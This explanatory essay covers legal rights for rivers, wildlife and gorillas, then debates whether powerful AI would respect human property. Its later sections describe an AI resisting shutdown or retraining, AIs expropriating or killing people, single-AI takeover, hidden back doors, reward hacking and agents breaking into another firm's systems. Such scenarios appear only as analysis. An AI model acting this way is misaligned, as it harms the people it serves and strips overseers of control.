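The American law professor Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans and rivers. He argued that the law had once treated children as less than full persons, and that each extension of rights to a new group had seemed unthinkable beforehand. The law had even given rights to corporations and trusts. Price (2021), in a tribute to Stone, explains that a forest could have a guardian to assert its rights, as a child or an incapacitated adult does.

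*Standing* is the right to bring a case to court. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had no standing to challenge a Disney ski resort. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent, according to USC Gould School of Law, where Stone taught. If a forest had rights, its guardian could sue over damage to the trees without first finding a person harmed by their loss, such as a hiker. The guardian would still need an income, and in later essays Stone suggested paying guardians from environmental trust funds, according to a Daily Journal review.

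In *Animal Property Rights* (2015), the Australian philosopher John Hadley argues that wild animals should have property rights in their habitat. People often justify property by saying that the owner worked the land or got there first. Hadley expects both arguments to fail for animals, so he relies on need. Animals can't feed themselves or breed without habitat, and the law already gives people property in things they could easily do without.

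Hadley would have guardians negotiate with landholders whose plans put animals at risk. But unless the guardian can also refuse, the landholder can listen and then go ahead anyway. *Animal property rights: justice or conservation?* puts the duty more strongly, saying that landholders must respect animals' habitat rights whether or not it suits them. In a talk, *Animal property rights and wild law*, Hadley also asks who the guardians will be.

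### Bradshaw's wildlife trusts

In *Animal Property Rights* (2018), the law professor Karen Bradshaw explains how wildlife might own property in the United States. She argues that American animals already have something close to property. In most states people can leave money in trust for a pet. The billionaire Leona Helmsley left $12 million to her dog, although a judge cut the sum to $2 million after her family objected. Wild animals may cross private land where a person would be trespassing. In 1917 a New York court held that the state owed a landowner nothing for trees felled by beavers the state had protected.

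Bradshaw imagines Congress transferring 150 million acres of national wildlife refuges to private trusts. People could also donate land to the trusts. Each trust would hold the land of a whole ecosystem, and any animal living there would automatically be a beneficiary. Human trustees would manage the land and have a legal duty to act for the animals.

Bradshaw rejects giving each animal its own share, because somebody would have to keep count of animals that constantly move. Giving land to separate species could set their representatives against each other. If an invasive fish had rights in a lake, for example, its representatives might use them in a way that wiped out the native fish. Congress would probably also favour popular animals. From 1989 to 1993, 12 of 236 vertebrate species received 40% of the money spent on helping such species recover. She allows some exceptions. A herd of wild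 mustangs might own land already set aside for it, and its managers could then keep out bison that competed for the grass.

She leaves open who would appoint the trustees, but proposes that a single private body of experts, such as conservation biologists, set standards for all the trusts. Trustees who broke the standards could lose their position. She wants only one such body because rival certifiers might compete by offering laxer standards.

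Trustees could sell land, but only under rules designed to protect the animals. Suppose a trust owns ten acres beside a growing city, worth $50,000 an acre, and remote land costs $1,000 an acre. The trust could sell the ten acres for $500,000 and buy 500 acres elsewhere. As in the bargains Coase described, both sides would gain, since houses would go where people value them most and the trust would get fifty times as much land, but the deal wouldn't help the frogs whose only pond was on the ten acres.

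Conflicts between species are harder to settle. Bradshaw tentatively suggests that trustees should aim for species to survive across generations, and that biologists should make the detailed rules. She admits this does not settle whether to manage a marsh for frogs or for flies, or whether trustees may let one species die out if that helps others survive. Trustees could avoid some of these choices by leaving the land alone, but some species would still go extinct and some animals would burn in wildfires. A trust might also have to pay for damage to its neighbours' land, because it would lack the government's immunity from many such claims.

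### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* (2017) made the Whanganui River and its tributaries a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, which the Act describes as a living whole from the mountains to the sea. Parliament passed the Act to settle the historical claims of the Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people, against the government. The river therefore got its rights through a negotiation between groups of people, one of which had been pressing its own claim to the river.

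Two people represent the river in an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint them jointly. The representatives must act in the river's interests.

Parliament gave Te Awa Tupua the parts of the riverbed that the government owned, with some exceptions, such as roads and railways. The representatives can't sell, give away or mortgage this land, although they can lease it for less than 35 years. That makes it harder to dispose of than land in one of Bradshaw's trusts. Private owners kept their parts of the bed, and the river can acquire these only with their consent.

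The river does not own its water, so a company that wants to dam or divert the river, or discharge waste into it, needs the usual official permits but not the consent of the river's representatives. Officials may decide to treat the representatives as an affected party, which gives them a say but no veto. The representatives may be able to withhold consent for use of the riverbed itself, so they have more control over a structure standing on the bed than over pollution flowing across it. Beulah Hern's title to her home in Cheshire likewise gave her more control over structures on her land than over pollution crossing it.

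Existing permits, private property rights and public access also continued. But when officials make decisions under certain laws, they must now "recognise and provide for" the river's status and explain in writing how they have done so. This could change the outcome of a close decision about a new project, but officials keep their discretion.

The river also has money. The government contributed to a NZ$30 million fund, and anyone may apply for a grant from it, according to Te Tari Whakatau's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a government summary. The representatives run the fund and can use its investment income for their own costs, but they must award the government's contribution through open competition. A 4% annual return on the whole fund would be NZ$1.2 million, which could pay for a good deal of planting along the banks but probably not for buying out a large power company.

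In 2025 the World Future Council gave the Act its first Global Impact Award, the Whanganui Chronicle reported. The award recognises the law's design and influence, so it isn't evidence that the river is healthier. To measure the river's health, researchers would need to compare its flow, pollution and fish before and after 2017, preferably alongside similar rivers that did not become legal persons. Knowing whether officials had refused or changed any projects because of the Act would also help.

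### Gorillas with digital wallets

In Rwanda, a startup called Tehanu tried giving animals money instead of land, an idea its founder, Jonathan Ledgard, calls *interspecies money*. Gilman and Rusagara (2024), who support the scheme, report that a family of mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park received a digital identity and a wallet in August 2024, with Tehanu as trustee. The pilot began with 19 gorillas, and three more were born during it, according to *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) by Adastra, a technology company that helped build the system.

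Tehanu's software identifies each gorilla in camera images by the distinctive pattern of its nose, the organisers explain in Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation*. They report 93% accuracy, according to ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, so the software would misidentify about one gorilla in 14. These errors may not matter much if the money pays for removing traps, which protects every gorilla in the area.

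ExplorersWeb says that the money came from existing conservation funding, but does not name a funder. If that is correct, the pilot was a new way to distribute money that people were already giving. Adastra describes a future version in which companies and institutions that affect nature would pay into the wallets.

An AI model analysed field data and hundreds of scientific papers and ranked the gorillas' needs, including safety, food and health, to decide how to spend the money. The system then sends small payments to local people's phones when they complete useful tasks. Adastra's examples are protecting territory, removing traps and monitoring the animals' health, and ExplorersWeb mentions planting trees and setting up cameras. Neither gives the total amount or a breakdown of what the gorillas' money bought.

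Adastra claims that the AI worked out the gorillas' "true priorities more accurately than scientists" because it lacked human bias. It gives no data to support this, and it is hard to see what data could. The model learned from scientists' work, and the gorillas can't tell us which ranking was right. A better test would be whether the gorillas had fewer injuries from traps, or more surviving infants, than similar families outside the pilot. Neither Adastra nor Finextra reports such a result. The organisers told Finextra that they had not yet decided whether the system should work for individual animals, species or landscapes.

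Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the AI company Anthropic supplied technology for the payments. AWS describes them as "financial transactions by a non-human species", which overstates the gorillas' role, since people and software made every decision. Tehanu has estimated the value of the gorilla population at nearly $1.4 billion, or about 10% of Rwanda's annual output, according to Gilman and Rusagara. Finextra's *Tehanu completes world’s first ‘interspecies money’ transfer* puts it at $1.55 billion. These are estimates of what the gorillas are worth, and don't measure how much money they can spend.

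The wallets do not give the gorillas title to the forest either. If somebody wanted to build a road through it, Tehanu could offer to pay for a different route, but the wallet would not give Tehanu the right to refuse permission.

### What a trustee can do

One of the four things a victim may need in order to bargain is a negotiator, and a trustee can fill that role for animals. If the animals also have title to land, the trustee can refuse to sell it and go to court when someone damages it. Bradshaw expects wildlife trusts to sue polluting neighbours for nuisance, and thinks the threat of a lawsuit might persuade some to invest in cleaner equipment.

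But a court might treat the trust as Judge Neil treated the Ducktown farmers, and award damages without stopping the pollution. Suppose a smelter ruins a marsh with a market value of $50,000 and pays the trust that amount. The trust is as rich as before and the trustee can buy another marsh, but the ducks that lived in the first one may be dead.

Title also does little for animals that leave the land, such as a warbler that flies into an office window in the city. Bradshaw's proposal would not give animals a right to life, so people could still hunt them under the existing rules. Trustees could, however, ban hunting on the trust's land and sue trespassers. Bradshaw would keep the Endangered Species Act in force alongside the trusts.

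Bradshaw relies on public land and voluntary gifts, so the trusts might mostly hold land where the government already protects wildlife. In 1993 almost 80% of the species protected by the Endangered Species Act had some habitat on private land, and more than a third had none on federal land. These species would gain little unless private owners gave or sold land to the trusts.

Somebody also has to fund the trustees. Suppose a trust has 10,000 acres and spends $20 an acre each year on wardens, surveys and lawyers, or $200,000. At a 4% return, it would need an endowment of $5 million. Without that money, and with land at $2,000 an acre, it would have to sell 100 acres in the first year. It could sell timber or hunting rights instead, but selling hunting rights would mean letting hunters kill some of the trust's animals to fund the care of the others. Bradshaw thinks most people today would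 probably accept this.

A legislature can also take the title back. Bradshaw hopes that private ownership would protect habitat from changes of government, partly because the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. But she notes that the United States has expropriated some groups before, and the Cherokees' title did not save their land. Even if the government paid for the land, the animals would lose their home. Congress might also repeal a law that let them own property.

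New Zealand's Parliament can change the river's rights too. It amended the Act in July 2026, though only on a minor point. Taking away the river's legal status would be harder politically, because it would break a settlement with the Whanganui Iwi, who could object on their own behalf. Many wild animals have no group of people with a comparable stake in their title.

### Who checks the trustees?

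A trustee may put his own interests ahead of the animals'. Bradshaw worries that a neighbour could bribe him to sell mineral rights or cut timber, and that the owners would never find out. Animals can't sue a bad trustee or ask for a new one. Conservation charities might watch him, but they depend on donors who prefer popular animals. She replies that judges already supervise people who manage property for children, and that the officials who run public land face similar pressure from ranchers and mining companies. These are fair points, but a judge can help only if somebody notices the problem and has the right to bring a case.

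The Whanganui arrangement has more safeguards. Two groups with different interests choose the representatives, who must report to the iwi and are audited by the Auditor-General. Even if the representatives consent to a project, officials must still consider its effects on the river, so a company can't avoid that review just by winning over the representatives.

Tehanu leaves the choice of tasks largely to software. ExplorersWeb objects that nobody can hold a computer accountable for a bad decision, and quotes a 1979 IBM training manual to that effect. Tehanu itself could answer for mistakes as trustee, but only if somebody had the power to make it.

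Even an honest trustee may not know what the animals want. A farmer selling his plot knows the lowest price he would accept, but frogs have no such price, so any figure is the trustee's guess at what the land is worth to them. Bradshaw's standard gives the trustee something to measure, but he could meet it while thousands of animals starved, as long as the species survived. Hadley's focus on basic needs takes more account of individual animals, but a trustee still can't meet the needs of both a wolf and the deer it wants to eat.

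A river's interests are vaguer still. The Act defines health and well-being to include economic and social as well as environmental health, so a representative could argue in good faith that a new business on the bank was good for the river. Defenders of guardianship can reply that guardians also decide for babies, who can't say what they want. But people broadly agree about what babies need, and a baby may grow up to challenge what the guardian did.

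Local people may also lose out. Bradshaw accepts that giving public land to animals could hurt poorer Americans, who would lose a share in its value. Ranchers would oppose her plan because wildlife competes with their cattle for grass. She suggests that trusts could pay local taxes on what they earn from the land and compensate ranchers for livestock killed by predators. Another objection is that people whose ancestors were denied land should receive it before animals do. Bradshaw answers that those people already have the right to own land, and that she is proposing the same right for animals. This answer seems weak, because a right to own land doesn't give anyone land, and her plan would give animals millions of acres as well as the right.

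The Rwandan pilot pays local people, which gives them a reason to keep the gorillas alive. But the work is casual and chosen by someone else's software, and the income stops if the funding does. Local people got a stronger position in New Zealand, where the iwi help choose the river's representatives and other users kept their existing rights, including permits to take water from the river or discharge into it.

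## Would powerful AI systems honour human property titles?

The gorillas in Rwanda depend on people to respect whatever rights they have. If AI systems came to do nearly all the world's work, people might depend on them in a similar way. People could still hold title to land, houses and shares, but those titles would be worth little unless the AI systems respected them.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson was optimistic that they would. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. The experts he met at a workshop that month cared more about giving robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something, and compared the question to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree looks for people he likes, low prices and little risk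 of robbery, rather than for short or sickly inhabitants or surveys of their values. Because he has stopped working, it hardly matters whether the locals need his skills, as long as they leave his savings alone.

Hanson expected people to be in this position once robots were vastly more capable than humans. People's savings would be safe if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. He expected the world to be so rich that even a modest income could buy a comfortable life.

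A retired foreigner is fairly safe because the courts that protect him also protect the locals, who would worry about their own property if judges let people rob him. But AIs might be able to have separate laws for themselves and for people. Hanson himself remarked that people don't much like wild animals, which don't keep the peace and are hard to do business with. AIs could see people the same way.

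### Trade between people and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with a more hostile relationship, between a company and an AI that is at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from the company's. Under today's law, the AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance then gives the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to destroy it.

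Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. With made-up payoffs, the game might look like this:

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 100 each | 150 each |
| Only one attacks | 120 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 120 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
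| Both attack | 20 each | 20 each |

Without trade, a side that attacks gets 120 instead of 100 if the other side is peaceful, and 20 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks. So both attack, and each gets 20.

Threatening to punish the AI would do little good, since it already expects people to switch it off. People could promise never to switch it off, but they can't prove that they will keep the promise as AIs become more powerful. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue.

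Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make ordinary deals that a court can enforce, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. Any one deal would be worth little compared with winning a war, but all the future deals together might be worth a lot. In the table, trade adds 50 to each side's payoff from peace, so keeping the peace now brings 150, more than the 120 from attacking a peaceful partner. Fines could also deter an AI that has money and contracts to lose.

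War remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better to fight. Peace also depends on how much each side gains from trade. If the AI's gain from trading with people were 10 instead of 50, it would do better to attack them. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something worth selling for longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage, which may lead AIs to pay people to do less valuable work so that the AIs can concentrate on more valuable work.

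The new rights could also increase the danger if AIs spent their earnings on becoming more powerful. Suppose that after years of trade, a surprise attack would bring the AI 160 instead of 120. It would then attack despite the benefits of trade, and people who expected this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, and that where the rights make any difference, they should on average reduce the risk. They add that the law could punish AIs for accumulating power. That would work only while people or other AIs were strong enough to enforce it.

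### Why nobody takes Alaska

Guive Assadi, whose explanation of Cherokee removal came up earlier, also wants AIs to have property rights. But he does not assume people will have work to sell. He thinks they could live entirely on rents and dividends, and that AIs would still leave their property alone.

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take the property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own, which is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't do this is that everyone else would fear being next. People would stop working and investing, and even those who kept their own property would find less to buy.

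He argues that AIs with property would have the same fear. If some of them robbed people, every AI would have to wonder whether it might be the next victim.

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and took crops from peasants between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The First World War and the civil war must explain some of that. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the economy needed, which would not be true of AIs that took property from idle landlords.

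Cherokee removal fits Assadi's argument less well. White Americans did not stop investing when Georgia gave away Cherokee farms, presumably because they didn't expect the same to happen to them. Assadi replies that removal made other Native nations less willing to negotiate, which made later wars worse. But those nations, unlike white Americans, had reason to fear being next, and their fear did not save the Cherokees' land.

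Guive Assadi considers three systems that AIs might prefer to ours, including one in which a single superintelligent AI owns everything. That AI would have no trading partners to frighten by seizing people's property, so property rights would not protect people from it. One AI would probably have to improve itself much faster than its rivals to reach this position. In one model of self-improvement, that depends on whether each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Assadi thinks a shortage of chips and new data would probably slow this down, and he puts the chance of such an intelligence explosion at 5–10%.

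Alternatively, AIs might respect only the property of those with superhuman skill at coordination. If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights at all. Assadi doubts that they could, because even rational parties fail to agree when they have secrets or can't commit to keeping a promise. Two AIs might build a third to enforce their agreement, but one could hide a back door in it.

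AIs that were merely much better than people at coordination might still tolerate human owners. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. But Amazon has to obey courts and police that are stronger than it is, so the example is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

The remaining possibility is that AIs respect each other's property just because they are all AIs. Assadi sees no particular reason for the world to divide into AIs and people rather than into rival groups that each contain both. He thinks a split between AIs and people becomes more likely if people deny AIs rights and so give them a shared grievance. In Haiti in 1804, for example, the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French after a successful slave revolt.

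### Owners who produce nothing

Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, doubted that robbing people would make AIs afraid for their own property. Americans can easily imagine themselves in the position of Alaskans, but if people did no useful work, they would be clearly distinct from the AIs that kept the economy running. The AIs could then take property from everyone who produced nothing without threatening anyone who worked.

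Assadi answered that a working AI may not always be useful. Newer models may eventually replace it, and it would then be living on its savings, as people are. If AIs had got used to robbing owners who don't work, it would be in danger, so it has a reason to defend people's property now.

This reply does not apply to an AI that expects never to become obsolete, perhaps because it can keep upgrading itself. Filan imagined a group of such AIs doing 60% of all work, while weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest robbed people. Filan said the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be best for simple, repetitive jobs.

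AIs might leave human property alone for fear that their own would be taken next, and this fear may protect people better when they own less. Suppose people own $100 of every $1,000 of the world's property and AIs own the rest. If taking the $100 reduced the value of the AIs' own property by 5%, they would lose $45 and come out $55 ahead. Now suppose people own only $10 of every $1,000. Taking it would leave the AIs worse off if their own $990 lost just over 1% of its value. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property, and by this reasoning human property might be safer once that happened.

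But one AI that stole the $10 could keep all of it, while other AIs bore most of the loss. The damage to trust is an externality, so the thief has little reason to care about it. Filan raised a related worry, that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, and that one attempt might set off others. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 39%. Assadi thought AIs might police each other to protect the system. If they didn't, the harm to AIs as a group would not prevent theft.

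### Pigs, ants and sloths

Filan also argued that if the strong spared the weak for fear of setting a bad example, people would hesitate to kill pigs in case AIs later treated people the same way. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, and presumably have thought about it, still eat meat.

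Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. He cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's suggestion that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could talk to them. People and AIs can already talk to each other. Filan replied that AIs might develop ways of cooperating that people understood no better than ants understand wages. Assadi said that even then, people could take part in the kinds of trade they did understand, as the ice cream seller does.

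Filan later brought up sloths, which are vegetarian and seem harmless, yet people cut down their forests. Assadi said that sloths can't understand land ownership or negotiate for a reservation. Filan answered that animals do, in some sense, understand not wanting to die, and that people don't respect even that. Assadi replied that the relationship isn't reciprocal, since animals often kill too. Filan pointed out that this was different from Assadi's original argument. If AIs spare people because they fear more powerful AIs, how people behave should not matter much.

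Filan seems right about this. A harmless sloth gives a logger no reason to spare its tree. People have a real advantage over sloths because they can negotiate, but negotiating does not force a stronger party to keep its side of a deal. The Cherokees, for example, negotiated for decades and still lost their land.

Assadi thinks that giving AIs property rights would reduce the danger to people but not remove it. He told AXRP that the risk of something like extinction or human slavery would be around 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some owners lose everything. His argument is mainly about *total* expropriation. He concedes that Thomas Jefferson's plan to get most Native land through partly forced sales made economic sense, though he does not call it just. AIs that were reluctant to take everything might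 likewise take much of what people own.

### A city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expect that it would not honour human property titles. They give their reasons in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are unsure whether there would be several competing AIs at all, since one might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals.

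Even if there were many AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for the AIs to include people in their agreements with each other. Two AIs could promise not to touch each other's property without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. Similarly, people who see a farmer take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he is a thief and refuse to do business with him.

They also think AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds. Suppose an AI takes someone's farm. The AIs it trades with would normally have to guess whether it might rob them too. If they could examine its mind and confirm that it would never rob another AI, they could keep trading with it. People probably couldn't join such an arrangement, because they couldn't tell an honest AI from one designed to cheat them.

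Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose workings are obscure even to themselves. An AI also can't inspect a successor that nobody has built yet, and that successor may be the AI most likely to make it obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first point by suggesting that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check. AIs might also design their successors to respect existing AIs' property, which would weaken Assadi's argument further.

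Assadi puts great weight on the fact that AIs would start out inside the human property system. He contrasts this with Tasmania, where British colonists took the whole island from people who had much simpler technology and had never shared a legal system with them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a city whose laws, from its first day, give mice most of the property and the power to make every big decision. The mice choose between options by running across a board, and the people who live there must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this would end, but they are fairly sure that people would take control.

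The example shows that starting out as the legal owner may not be enough to keep property. But mice don't know that they own anything, whereas people would notice at once if somebody took their houses. A three-year-old who has inherited a house might be a fairer comparison. He can't defend it or understand what it is worth, but adults look after it for him and a court can punish them if they steal it. Adults may do this partly because they were once children themselves and many have children of their own. AIs would need some other reason to protect an owner who could not protect himself.

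### AIs that obey the law by design

Powerful AI systems might honour human property titles because people train them to. AI companies write down how they want their models to behave, which can include obeying the law, and train the models accordingly. If this continues to work as AIs become more powerful, people could keep their property without having to threaten or pay anyone. The executives and politicians in charge would also have reasons to preserve the present system, since many of them are rich under it.

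However, training may not have the intended effect. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that learned to steer a boat in a video game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets. An AI rewarded for obeying the law might similarly learn to avoid being caught breaking it.

Even if training made an AI faithfully obey a company or a government, people's property would depend on whoever controlled that company or government. A law-abiding AI would not stop a legislature from changing the law, as Georgia's did before giving away Cherokee land.

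Assadi expects the first powerful AIs to be fairly easy to align (to give the goals their makers intend). He wants property rights mainly as protection against later generations of AI, whose values may drift. He also thinks a right to wages would encourage companies to take alignment seriously, since an AI that could keep its earnings would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to. Filan objected that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else. Assadi agreed that property rights would do much less for human safety if alignment were guaranteed permanently.

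### Buying, stealing and taxing

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) assumes that alignment has failed and that the AI does not care about people at all. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it.

In the simplest version of Thompson's model, people can still punish the AI. Suppose it gains $100 by stealing zinc and $60 by buying it, but loses $50 if people punish the theft. It will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. But people will punish it only if that costs them less than putting up with the theft. If the theft costs them $80, and they can recover the zinc and punish the AI for $30, the threat is believable. If doing so costs $90, they will put up with the theft, so the AI can steal safely.

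Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory if the rival would take less. The local AI may therefore *skim*, taking only part of what they produce so that they stay.

In a harsher version, people have nowhere to go. The AI may still choose to tax them rather than take everything they own, because people who lose everything will produce less in future. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who have an interest in their subjects' prosperity because they tax it.

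The AI skims or taxes, instead of stealing everything, when

*δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T*

*S* is what the AI gets this year by stealing everything, and *s* is what it gets in each later year, once people have fled or cut production. *T* is what it gets every year by taking a moderate share. The *discount factor*, *δ*, is what a dollar next year is worth to the AI today, so a patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. The left-hand side is today's value of the income the AI would lose next year by stealing everything now, and the right-hand side is what it gives up this year by holding back.

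If *S* is $100, *T* is $40 and *s* is $10, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least two-thirds.

| Discount factor | Value today of a moderate share every year | Value today of stealing everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $80 | $110 | Steals everything |
| 0.9 | $400 | $190 | Takes a moderate share |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backup copies of itself. But an AI that expected a rival to destroy it next year would have little reason to wait.

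Even a patient AI would not be honouring anyone's title, because each year it would take as much as suited it and owners could not refuse. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people might feed, educate and care for them if that made them more productive.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in what people produce later. People can protect themselves by producing just enough zinc for their own use, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this from the economist Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose the zinc is worth $50 to the AI on delivery, net of the price, and the AI could earn $30 now by doing something else. It will pay in advance if a dollar on delivery is worth at least 60 cents to it today.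 Otherwise, it ignores people, and they live on the little they produce.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But in every version after the first, people are safe only because the AI wants what they produce. Suppose it could take over the mines and run them with its own machines, so that stealing everything brought it $50 in each later year instead of $10. It would then gain an extra $60 in the first year and $10 in every later year, so the more patient it was, the more attractive theft would be. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human output valuable, but the AI might have a better use for the land and energy that people need to produce it.

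If people moved to a rival's territory or refused to produce more zinc, an AI that had no use for their zinc would not be worried. In the model, such an AI ignores people, and they survive on what they make for themselves. This assumes that an AI that ignores people does them no harm, but an AI that doesn't want a farmer's crops can still kill the crops with its smoke.

In two footnotes, Thompson extends the model to pollution. People who can punish an AI for stealing may also be able to punish it for polluting, even if it wants nothing from them, because a fine or a power cut would still set back its goals. Thompson also expects that a patient AI that taxes people would keep its pollution at a sustainable level. It would do so to protect its income, so an AI that takes no income from people would not have this reason to limit its pollution.

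Thompson considers an AI that is indifferent to what people own and, drawing on Coase, suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. He adds that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find the money. But neighbours who have $40 and need $100 may be unable to raise the rest, however good their reason. It is also unclear what a self-sufficient AI would accept as payment. If people owned something it wanted but were too weak to punish it, it could take that thing instead of bargaining for it.

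## Would honoured titles stop side effects from an AI economy?

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist worries that markets are pushing companies to build an AI that kills everyone. A reader replied that people could in principle bargain over this danger, as Coase described, if property rights were strong and deals were cheap to make. The reader thought weak property rights were the bigger obstacle, because governments tend to collapse eventually and their citizens then lose their titles. The economist agreed that property rights were not strong enough.

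Suppose this obstacle goes away. AI systems do almost all the work, and courts enforce every human title to land, houses and shares as reliably as they do in a well-run country today. A farmer could still lose nearly everything that makes his land worth having, even though he doesn't have to worry that an AI will seize it.

### Heat and sunlight

The owner of a field can keep people and machines off it, but he does not own the air that blows across it, the warmth of that air or the sunlight before it reaches the ground. An AI company can change all three without leaving its own land.

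Waste heat is a useful example because no filter can remove it. Nearly all the energy that computers and factories use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so one watt per square metre is about 510 terawatts in total. As a rough rule, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.8 °C.

| Energy use | Heat per square metre | Eventual warming |
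|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (roughly today's world total) | 0.04 watts | 0.03 °C |
| 510 terawatts | 1 watt | 0.8 °C |
| 5,100 terawatts | 10 watts | 8 °C |

Today's waste heat hardly matters for the planet as a whole, and carbon dioxide from burning fuel warms it far more. But an economy that used about 250 times as much energy could make much of the world's farmland useless through waste heat alone. Energy use would reach that level in about 280 years if it grew 2% a year, or in about 30 years at 20%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after full automation, expect interest rates many times higher than 5% once robots can build more robots without waiting for workers, so the faster growth is at least conceivable.

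This is an illustration, not a forecast. The rule comes from much smaller changes and may be quite inaccurate at 8 °C. The oceans would also delay the warming. The amount of warming depends on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only if they absorb more than the surface they cover. Nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, adds all of its heat.

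Nobody trespasses on the farmer's land in this example. If 10,000 companies release equal shares of the heat, each one warms his field by 0.0008 °C, and he would struggle to persuade a court that this was a substantial interference. The Utah farmers faced a similar problem when the smelters' fumes mixed, but they could at least sue all the smelters in one valley.

Companies could also intercept sunlight before it reaches Earth. If satellites intercepted 1% of it, Earth would cool by about 2 °C, by the same rule. Charles Crocker built a wall that blocked his neighbour's light because he wanted the neighbour's land, but a company that puts panels in orbit might not want anybody's land.

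### Compensation at market price

Even when a title is secure, the state can usually buy the land compulsorily, and a court can award damages instead of stopping a nuisance. Either way, the owner tends to receive something close to market price. As at Ducktown, this deters a company less as its profits grow, and Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect the gap between profits and compensation to widen. They think hardly any asset is as poorly suited to benefit from automation as an ordinary house. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want it. Most of its price comes from an ageing building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The damages for ruining a house might therefore hardly rise while companies' profits soared.

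For a price to be fair, the owner must also be able to use the money to buy something similar elsewhere. A family whose street becomes too noisy can move to a quieter one, but if the whole region becomes too hot, even a bigger house there may be just as hot.

Damages also have to fall on someone who can change what the AI does. The nearest observed case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's legal rights did not deter the agents. The consequences, including a Senate investigation reported by Axios, fell on OpenAI.

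### Taxes and rents

An owner can also lose land because it becomes too valuable. Suppose a couple own a farm worth $200,000 and pay a 1% property tax, or $2,000 a year. Then energy companies start buying land nearby for generators, and the tax office values the farm at $20 million. The tax is now $200,000 a year, which is more than the farm earns. The couple have to sell, even if the companies that drove up the price never made them an offer.

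The couple leave with $20 million, so they are hardly poor, but they have lost the power to refuse, which was the main protection their title gave them. If land prices have risen similarly everywhere, they may not be able to afford another farm and the tax on it either.

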